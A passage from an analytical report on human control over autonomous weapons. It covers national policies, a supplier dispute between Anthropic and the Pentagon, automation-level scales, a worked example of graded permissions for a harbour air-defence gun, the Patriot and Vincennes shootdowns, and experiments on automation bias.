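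These are forecasts and do not authorise anyone to field such a system today. Other passages are more cautious. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" that it does not provide, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. An appendix adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking.

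The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and an official also stated that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second claim may be accurate if "AI technologies" means recent machine-learning tools. It can't be true of the whole arsenal, because American ships have long carried defensive guns with an automatic mode that selects incoming missiles.

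The new doctrine matters most as a sign of what the armed forces expect to request. If planners assume that machines will initiate attacks, they will write requirements for such machines, and reviewers will receive more requests to approve them.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered work on drones and robots. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team must send the President a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

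Sources disagree about how much of this requires action by Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires statutory authorisation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the President can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It adds that the commander would need Senate confirmation and that the special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The project's leaders have written that the Defense Secretary can delegate his existing authorities without new legislation.

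The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. In October, National Law Review described this provision as appearing only in the Senate version. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, also lists provisions on autonomous weapons policy in the drafts of the bill.

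The command's plan for buying weapons could make the directive harder to follow. Project Agincourt's leaders wrote on 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat tests weapons more realistically than any range can, but the directive counts a prototype as fielded once forces put it into operational use. An autonomous weapon that needs senior review would therefore need its second approval before a trial in combat. If units want to try new software every few weeks, officials will have to approve broad classes of change in advance, review changes very quickly or grant waivers.

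### British policy

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence considers it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits within which it operates. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences might have to fire before any person could react.

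"Involvement" is a weaker word than "control". The officer who set the harbour gun's sector and hours at dusk was involved in what it did at three in the morning, even if the console was empty and nobody could have stopped it. British policy would allow this where the context justified it, and the ministry judges the context. The policy thus resembles the American standard, but has no published list of exemptions.

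The ministry added internal duties in November 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI in defence. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether the organisation's AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and more serious risks need more senior approval.

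Britain's JSP 936 applies to AI throughout defence, including software for maintenance or recruitment, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomy in weapons, whether or not they use AI. A gun that uses simple radar rules to fire at anything above a certain speed would fall under the American directive but probably not under JSP 936. Naming one officer for each organisation makes it easier to establish who should have noticed a problem. But that officer may be responsible for dozens of systems, and cannot examine each weapon as closely as people could in a dedicated review.

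### French and Chinese definitions

In 2021 the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully from partially autonomous lethal weapons. A fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules, including those on engaging targets, beyond the framework people have set, and can act without the military command assessing the situation. The committee thought France should renounce such weapons. It considered a partially autonomous weapon acceptable under conditions, even one that identifies and engages targets itself, if commanders have assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks within set limits. The harbour gun would be partially autonomous while it selected drones inside its sector, and fully autonomous only if it could extend the sector by itself. Under American policy, it would count as autonomous in both cases.

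China's 2022 working paper lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes or controls it at any point during the task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that take it beyond human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but stays under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. Many weapons fit neither description. For example, a homing missile that nobody can recall does not meet the definition of an acceptable weapon, but it is not clearly unacceptable either, because it doesn't learn or kill indiscriminately. The criteria come from a diplomatic paper, so they do not show what rules the Chinese armed forces follow.

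### Limits set by suppliers

A company can restrict military use of its product in the sales contract. Anthropic, an American AI developer, supplied its models to the Pentagon's classified networks on terms that barred their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a firm's products out of military contracts, and the President told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

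According to NDTV's summary, Anthropic argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could eventually resolve the first objection but not the second. The reliability argument carries some weight because a developer knows its models' failures better than most customers do.

The Pentagon replied that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A spokesman said in February that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, so the immediate quarrel was over who had the authority to rule them out. The June memorandum adds that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. This practical concern is strongest for a remote switch that could turn off a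 system during a battle, and weaker for a restriction that both sides agreed to before the sale, because the Pentagon can plan around it or buy elsewhere.

Anthropic sued in March 2026, and the first rulings were mixed. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were likely unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another statute, but agreed to hear that case quickly. Both rulings were provisional and concerned the government's treatment of the company. Neither court decided whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons or required the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms.

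The June memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this provision as aimed at AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A single refusal in negotiations might not be enough to end a contract, because the wording requires a repeated pattern and agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The provision will still discourage suppliers from asking for such limits.

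Anthropic's competitor OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. The wording OpenAI published bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement, this restriction prohibits much less than Anthropic's did, and the Pentagon can change what it covers by rewriting its own policy.

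## How is authority divided between operator and machine?

Designers who give a machine graded authority set its level of independence separately for each function in an attack, such as tracking or firing. Armed forces have used the individual parts of such designs for decades. Recent proposals combine these parts, but none includes results from an actual weapon.

### Ten levels for underwater robots

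The best-known scale of automation comes from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators remotely control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous robots did not exist, and murky water and delayed signals made direct control difficult, so they looked for arrangements in between. In one system from their MIT laboratory, a mechanical arm could unscrew a nut by turning it, pulling, and repeating until the force showed that the nut was free. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick, or stop the arm with a button.

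The report set out ten levels of automation. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the levels were a response to the popular belief that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the condensed version that later writers usually cite and applies it to the harbour gun.

| Level | What the computer does | The harbour gun at this level |
|---|---|---|
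| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds the drone, aims and fires |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen lists every object in range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the three nearest drones |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen highlights one drone |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The gun fires at that drone once the operator agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The gun fires after three seconds unless the operator stops it |
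| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The gun fires and reports each shot |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The gun fires, and the operator can look up what it did |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The gun fires and reports only what its software treats as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The gun fires and accepts no commands |

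Under the American categories, a gun at levels 1 to 5 is semi-autonomous, because the operator selects every target. At level 6 it becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, if three seconds is enough time for the operator to stop it.

### Grading four functions separately

A single level of automation cannot describe a gun that finds targets automatically but fires only on command. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. On the harbour gun, these are the radar search, the classifier's labelling, the selection of a drone, and aiming and firing. On a quiet day, every function except the decision might be highly automated. When a large group of drones approaches, an officer could raise the level of automation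 for the decision and leave the other three functions unchanged.

Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to choose each grade of automation mainly by its effect on the people working with the machine, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Automation changes people's work as well as taking some of it over. An operator who no longer searches the sky has to check the classifier's labels, which requires different skills.

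*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation of a pilot's tasks. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were significantly higher under manual control than under either form of automation. Pilots responded to a monitoring task faster under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommends, on grounds of performance alone, that pilots keep final control of weapon release. The findings support dividing authority by function, but a pilot who responds quickly may still fire at something the computer misidentified.

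### Why a single scale misleads

According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the 1978 table of ten levels covered only "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers later applied it to whole teams of people and machines. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

One objection is that a higher level does not always give the machine more power. Even a computer that only lists options can steer the decision if it filters the list and the person has no other source of information. If the harbour screen shows only three of ten drones, the software has ruled out the other seven before the operator chooses.

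The level of autonomy also depends on how broadly one defines the task. Johnson and colleagues cite the Urban Challenge, a driverless-car race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some cars could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous on an empty road but semi-autonomous on the full course. By the same reasoning, the harbour gun is fully autonomous at tracking even if it never fires without approval.

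The scale also barely describes how people and machines work together. Level 6 originally required the computer to inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying list of human and computer functions had no stop function. A weapon designer working from that list could leave out the stop control, which is the most important one.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that scales defining levels of autonomy gave designers little help, and recommended that the Pentagon stop relying on them. The board still wanted the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012).

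The board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". Bornstein (2015) later repeated this definition to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. Because the definition applies to particular actions, a weapon can be autonomous in some actions and not in others.

The board's report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which lists common misconceptions about autonomy. According to the University of Colorado's summary, these include the beliefs that autonomy has a single dimension, that it comes in clearly separate levels, and that full autonomy would make human collaboration unnecessary.

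Grading each function separately addresses the first complaint, since it can show that a gun tracks targets automatically but leaves the operator to select them. It doesn't fully address the complaint about collaboration, because Johnson and colleagues argue that the four-function model still ignores how people and machines depend on each other. If the classifier labels a rescue drone as hostile, the operator's "manual" decision starts from a false label. A good design must therefore specify what the operator can check independently, for example by looking at the camera image.

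### Modes and orders in military use

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, lets a crew choose how much of an engagement to automate. Published accounts describe its modes differently. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists four:

- In semi-automatic mode, people judge when to shoot and at what.
- In "automatic special" mode, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out.
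- In automatic mode, the system keeps the operators informed but works without them.
- In "casualty" mode, the system does whatever it calculates will best protect the ship.

According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Aegis crews write "doctrine statements", rules that specify which kinds of threat the system may engage and how much of the engagement it may automate. A crew could allow automatic fire at low-flying missiles but require a human command to fire at aircraft. A separate switch prevents Aegis from firing missiles, whatever the rules allow.

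Phalanx is the close-in gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for and tracks objects, assesses whether they are threats largely from their speed and course, fires, and checks the result. In manual mode it still tracks and assesses objects and recommends firing, but an operator gives the command.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the nearby battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar-guided missiles. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The automatic mode evidently did not adequately account for friendly ships behind the target.

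Air-defence commanders also limit firing through weapons control orders, which apply to human gunners as well as automatic weapons:

- Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Under "weapons tight", units fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

A commander can set different orders for drones and for aircraft, and change them as the situation develops. The order determines how certain an identification must be, and the weapon's mode determines whether a person or a machine makes it. In automatic mode under "weapons tight", the harbour gun would need positive evidence that a drone was hostile before firing. Under "weapons free", it might shoot down the port authority's survey drone because nothing had marked it as friendly. "Weapons free" is therefore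 hard to justify where civilian drones are flying.

British defence researchers developed Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), a graded scheme for fast-jet cockpits, around the end of the 1990s. The pilot may perform a task alone, ask the computer for advice, receive advice unprompted, authorise the computer to act, let it act unless the pilot revokes the action, or leave the task to it entirely. The pilot assigns a level to each task before the flight and can change it in the air. For example, a pilot might let the computer release decoy flares but keep control of weapon release. Unlike most scales, PACT lets the user set the levels, but a pilot under pressure may forget which task is at which level.

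NATO's STANAG 4586, a standard for drone control stations, has five levels that divide authority among people. At level 1 a station receives the drone's data indirectly, and at level 2 it receives the data directly. Level 3 adds control of the drone's sensors and other payloads, level 4 adds control of its flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. The levels don't measure the drone's autonomy, since a station with level 4 control might steer it by hand or give it a route to follow. At the harbour, police with level 2 access could watch video from a navy drone but not redirect it. A graded design needs similar rules on who may grant permissions, because without them two headquarters could give the same weapon conflicting permissions.

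### The parts of a graded design

A modern graded design combines these older ideas with software that checks permissions while the machine is running. A complete design would include:

- classes of action, ranked by the harm each could do if it went wrong
- a permission for each class, from acting freely to acting only on approval
- conditions, such as place, time, target type, classifier confidence and working communications
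- escalation to a named person when a case falls outside those conditions
- expiry, so that a permission ends unless somebody renews it
- revocation, so that a person can end it sooner
- a safe default for when the communications link fails
- a log of what the machine detected and did, and who had permitted it.

Classifier confidence is an easy condition to misread. Suppose ten attack drones and 1,000 harmless objects, mostly birds, cross the gun's sector in one day, and the classifier labels 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag about ten attack drones and about ten harmless objects, so about half of its alarms will be false. Adding further conditions, such as a minimum speed and several drones approaching at once, would remove most of the false alarms, but would also stop the gun from acting without approval against a single slow attack drone.

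A machine's authority can expire without a communications link, but revoking it requires one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical architecture that ties each AI system to an identified legal person and checks the system's authority when it acts. In the paper's section on defence, a machine that is out of contact loses its mission authority at preset limits, and a revocation takes effect only when the link returns. An officer therefore can't rely on revocation to stop a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming. Expiry can stop it, but only if somebody set a suitable limit before launch. A fixed gun is easier to stop because a cable can connect it to the console and a switch can cut its power.

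The safe default when a weapon loses contact with its operator depends on the weapon. A drone can fly home or ditch in the sea. If a gun defending a harbour holds fire, boats are safe from it but the port is undefended, and an enemy who knows this will attack the communication link first. If the gun keeps firing, nobody can stop it when a fishing boat appears. The designer must choose between these risks separately for each kind of action.

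Escalation also takes time, and a duty officer on the other side of the base is unlikely to study the situation and reply within 50 seconds. So the design must specify what happens if no reply comes in time, and the officer needs to approve that rule before the attack.

A machine can also have authority over a person. *Governance & Autonomy* (Gharib, Lollini and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that helps drivers overtake. A driver with a clear view keeps full authority. If the driver has to depend on roadside sensors, the system may monitor and give warnings, and it may brake or prevent the lane change if it calculates that the manoeuvre is unsafe. The harbour gun could similarly block a shot while a boat was below the target, even if the operator pressed the trigger. The operator might still need a way to override the block, for instance if a drone was diving at that boat.

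The software that enforces permissions should be separate from the classifier, so that a classifier update can't widen what the gun may do. Aerospace engineers use a similar separation in run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a complex controller.

### The harbour gun under attack

Engaging ten drones in 50 seconds leaves five seconds per drone. An operator is more likely to have time to approve every shot if they can approve one target while the gun is firing at another. For example, if the operator takes four seconds to examine and approve a drone, the gun takes three seconds to turn, fire and check the result, and every first burst hits, ten drones take 70 seconds when the operator and gun take turns, but 43 seconds when their work overlaps.

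| Arrangement | Time needed for ten drones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves a drone, waits for the gun, then approves the next | 10 × (4 + 3) = 70 seconds | Seven destroyed, three arrive |
| The operator approves the next drone while the gun is firing | (10 × 4) + 3 = 43 seconds | All destroyed, with four seconds' attention to each |
| The operator examines the group for ten seconds and approves all ten | 10 + (10 × 3) = 40 seconds | All destroyed after one decision |
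| The gun selects the drones itself | 10 × 3 = 30 seconds | All destroyed, while the operator can only watch and stop the gun |

On these figures, speed alone does not justify letting the gun select its own targets. Overlapping approvals or a single approval for the whole group would keep the gun semi-autonomous and still defend the port. But the margins are small. With group approval, three extra bursts after misses would take nine seconds and leave one second to spare. Four seconds is also little time to question a label, and automation bias makes quick agreement more likely. Investigators have linked that bias to friendly-fire deaths involving the Patriot air-defence system.

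At 80 metres per second, the drones would arrive in 25 seconds, and the gun could destroy only eight of them even if it selected every target itself. The navy would need a second gun or earlier detection. Earlier detection would also give the operator more time, so better sensors can sometimes be an alternative to more autonomy.

The next table gives one possible set of permissions. The numbers are illustrative, and a navy would need trials to set real ones.

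| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | The gun's permission | Conditions and expiry | If the operator's link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Almost none | Acts freely | None | Continues |
| Warning by siren and radio | Needless alarm | Acts and reports | An object is closing on the harbour | Continues |
| Jamming a drone's signals | A rescue drone crashes, or boats lose satellite navigation | Acts unless the operator stops it within five seconds | 90% confidence, no registered rescue flight, 60 seconds per use | Stops |
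| Firing at drones over open water | It destroys a civilian drone, or stray rounds hit something | Acts on approval, but an officer may let it select drones for five minutes | 95% confidence; for self-selection, also at least four drones and no boat in the field of fire | Holds fire |
| Firing near boats | It kills civilians | Fires only when the duty officer orders that shot | The officer has a live camera view, and the order lapses after ten seconds | Holds fire |

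Jamming comes before firing because it usually does less damage, but it may not affect a drone that follows a stored route without satellite navigation. Waiting to see whether jamming works would also use up part of the 50 seconds.

Ranking actions by the harm they could do can overlook the harm of not acting, as with firing near boats. If a drone is diving at a ferry, holding fire could kill more passengers than shooting. The table leaves that choice to the duty officer, who may have only a few seconds to decide. The harbour authorities could avoid some of these cases by stopping ferry traffic during an alert. Boulanin and colleagues recommend this kind of limit on a weapon's surroundings.

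### Proposals from 2026

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) describes an architecture for civilian robots, such as one that delivers meals in a care home, but it contains most of the parts above. The premise of ARC, or Autonomous Robotics Compliance, is that a robot's ability to do a task does not give it permission to do it. The AI model is tested first, and then the whole robot is independently certified. Finally, the site operator and a named responsible person issue a grant that allows one robot to do one class of task at one site.

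The harm a robot could cause limits how much autonomy a grant can allow. A robot that physically assists people must have live supervision, however good its record is. The maximum is also lower for robots that learn on site than for those with frozen software. If a robot no longer meets the conditions of its grant, its autonomy automatically drops by one level. An injury that needs treatment ends the grant.

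Tying permission to a site would suit the harbour gun but not a patrol boat, whose surroundings change by the hour. An enemy could also exploit automatic demotion by sending decoys to provoke errors until the gun lost its permissions.

Eide and Holt's main evidence is a Google DeepMind benchmark on which leading AI models of 2025 broke physical safety constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. This suggests that the whole system needs to be tested, but it does not show that ARC would prevent accidents. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from Wybe Labs, the company that devised ARC's certification and authorisation schemes.

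ARC's example of promotion to greater autonomy requires 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention at most. The company describes these thresholds as proposals without empirical validation. Because 400 hours is a small sample, a robot that needs interventions three times as often as the limit allows would still meet this condition about one time in five, if interventions occur at random. An air-defence gun could complete 400 hours without facing an attack, so engagements in realistic trials would be a better measure than hours.

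*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) responds to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's control over how it uses a model's output, how it routes tasks among models, which software versions it runs, what constraints apply, what records it keeps and who gives final approval. In the proposed design, suppliers' models only analyse information. State-owned software around the models applies confidence thresholds, sends difficult cases to more senior people, keeps the log and can restore an earlier version. At the harbour, this would stop a supplier from changing the classifier overnight without the navy's consent.

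The same framework would restrict the gun more than the permission table does. Wei and Shu require that a model's output never directly trigger force, so a gun that relied on such a model could not select drones itself, even for five minutes. They describe their argument as conceptual, not experimental. They also withhold the internal methods as trade secrets, which makes the design hard for others to test.

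*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, also keeps any effect on a weapon system under direct human control. It varies an AI assistant's independence by the type of work. The assistant has the most freedom with routine administrative data. It may suggest courses of action to an operational commander, but at the tactical level it may only give alerts and suggestions.

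None of these proposals explains how to grade lethal force. ARC is about civilian robots, the other two require a person to authorise force, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Designers who want to let a gun select targets under set conditions can learn more from Aegis and Phalanx, but much of the performance data on those systems is not public.

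## Do human supervisors really exercise control?

People who supervise weapons sometimes have much less control than their role suggests. Some cannot intervene in time, because the machine acts before they have understood the situation. Others could intervene but accept the machine's output. Accident inquiries describe both failures in detail, although they cover only cases that went wrong. In experiments, researchers count good decisions as well as bad ones, but the tasks are much simpler than air defence.

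### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

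The battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight towards the crew. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in a paper for CNAS (2017) that the system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. The British summary doesn't specify which mode was in use, but it describes a crew that decided to launch, so there was, in the popular phrase, a human in the loop.

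The inquiry found eight contributory factors. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles mainly by how they fly. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many models available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit warnings did not show. The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes.

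The crew also lacked their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked communications links, not that a computer fired by itself. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

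Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to identify false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A minute was therefore long enough to prevent the shootdown, but nothing on the display gave the crew a reason to wait, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

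In April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Patriot had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). The board's full report is secret, and the public summary doesn't give the battery's operating mode or how much time its crew had. The summary describes the general operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software.

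The board thought this way of working suited a heavy missile attack but not the war that Patriot crews were fighting. In 30 days the crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft among eleven targets. That percentage is more useful to an operator than the rate per sortie, because the operator needs to know how often a target the system selects is friendly.

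*Not by Widgets Alone*, an article in the Armed Forces Journal, describes the main human failing as a loss of "effective control", which it defines as operators, rather than the automated system, making the final decision on each engagement. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator involvement. More involvement would help only if operators had better information, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a decision and got it wrong.

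### The USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had made the opposite kind of mistake. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner's movements correctly, but the crew misread them or misreported them to the captain.

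The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time the ship was also fighting Iranian speedboats.

| | What the crew reported or remembered | What Aegis recorded |
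|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only a civilian code |
| Altitude near the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | More than 12,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The equipment partly caused the false identification. An operator had pointed his identification query at the airport as the airliner took off. The query did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After the operator announced a possible F-14, the crew interpreted later information to fit that identification. Navy medical specialists called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to match what they expect.

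The inquiry could not fully explain why crew members believed the aircraft was descending. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, offers a convincing explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 now belonged to an American jet far away. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer he received described that jet, which was descending at 450 knots. The inquiry's timeline supports this account, because it records track 4474 at 448 knots and about 110 nautical miles away shortly before the ship fired.

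The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and gave off no signals typical of a fighter. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew better information. On the Vincennes, one officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

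Investigators disagreed about how much the errors mattered. The investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied in his endorsement that a correct altitude would probably not have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Crowe was also defending the Navy's conduct and placed the main responsibility on Iran.

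The Vincennes shootdown shows that human judgement is not a safe baseline for judging machines. But a more automatic ship would not necessarily have avoided shooting down the airliner. Aegis could track an aircraft but could not identify its type, so a ship programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have shot it down.

### Experiments on automation bias

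Experiments can measure how often people correct a machine, which accidents do not show. Experimenters give people advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. An early military example is Mary Cummings's 2004 study of decision aids for redirecting missiles in flight. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites it among earlier studies that dealt mostly with aviation, had limited samples or did not cover AI.

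Their own experiment involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from features such as tail shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they presented the adviser as an AI or a human, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Some rounds had no advice.

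Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

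The result is a reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI will make operators more careful. It does not prove that such courses do harm, because the researchers measured people's backgrounds and did not assign them to training. Few participants were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because half of the types of advice were correct.

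Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
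|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. This suggests that cadets pay attention to evidence about a system's reliability, although in the experiment the description did not predict whether the advice was right.

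The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and her colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds with a four-in-nine chance of an AI adviser, which would give about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice, which would greatly exaggerate distrust of the AI. The table would also understate how often cadets gave in to wrong advice that contradicted their first answer.

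Other limits affect how far the findings apply to weapons. The cadets had studied military decision-making and AI, but they also answered in 2025, while the public answered in 2022, and the two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference. No lives depended on the answers, and the experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

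The survey may understate the problem in air defence, because its participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. People who have already formed an opinion are probably better placed to question a machine. The Patriot crew saw the computer's symbol first and had no independent view of the aircraft.

With that caution, the rates give some idea of how many errors a human check can prevent. In the earlier example, the harbour gun's classifier produced about ten false alarms a day. An operator who accepted 18 per cent of them would approve about two wrong shots a day, and one who accepted 8 per cent would approve slightly less than one. Either operator would prevent most of the errors, but the system would still be unsafe.

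### Targeting at scale

Armed forces also use AI to suggest targets that people then approve and attack with ordinary weapons. These decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, but they raise the same question of whether human supervisors really exercise control. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants.

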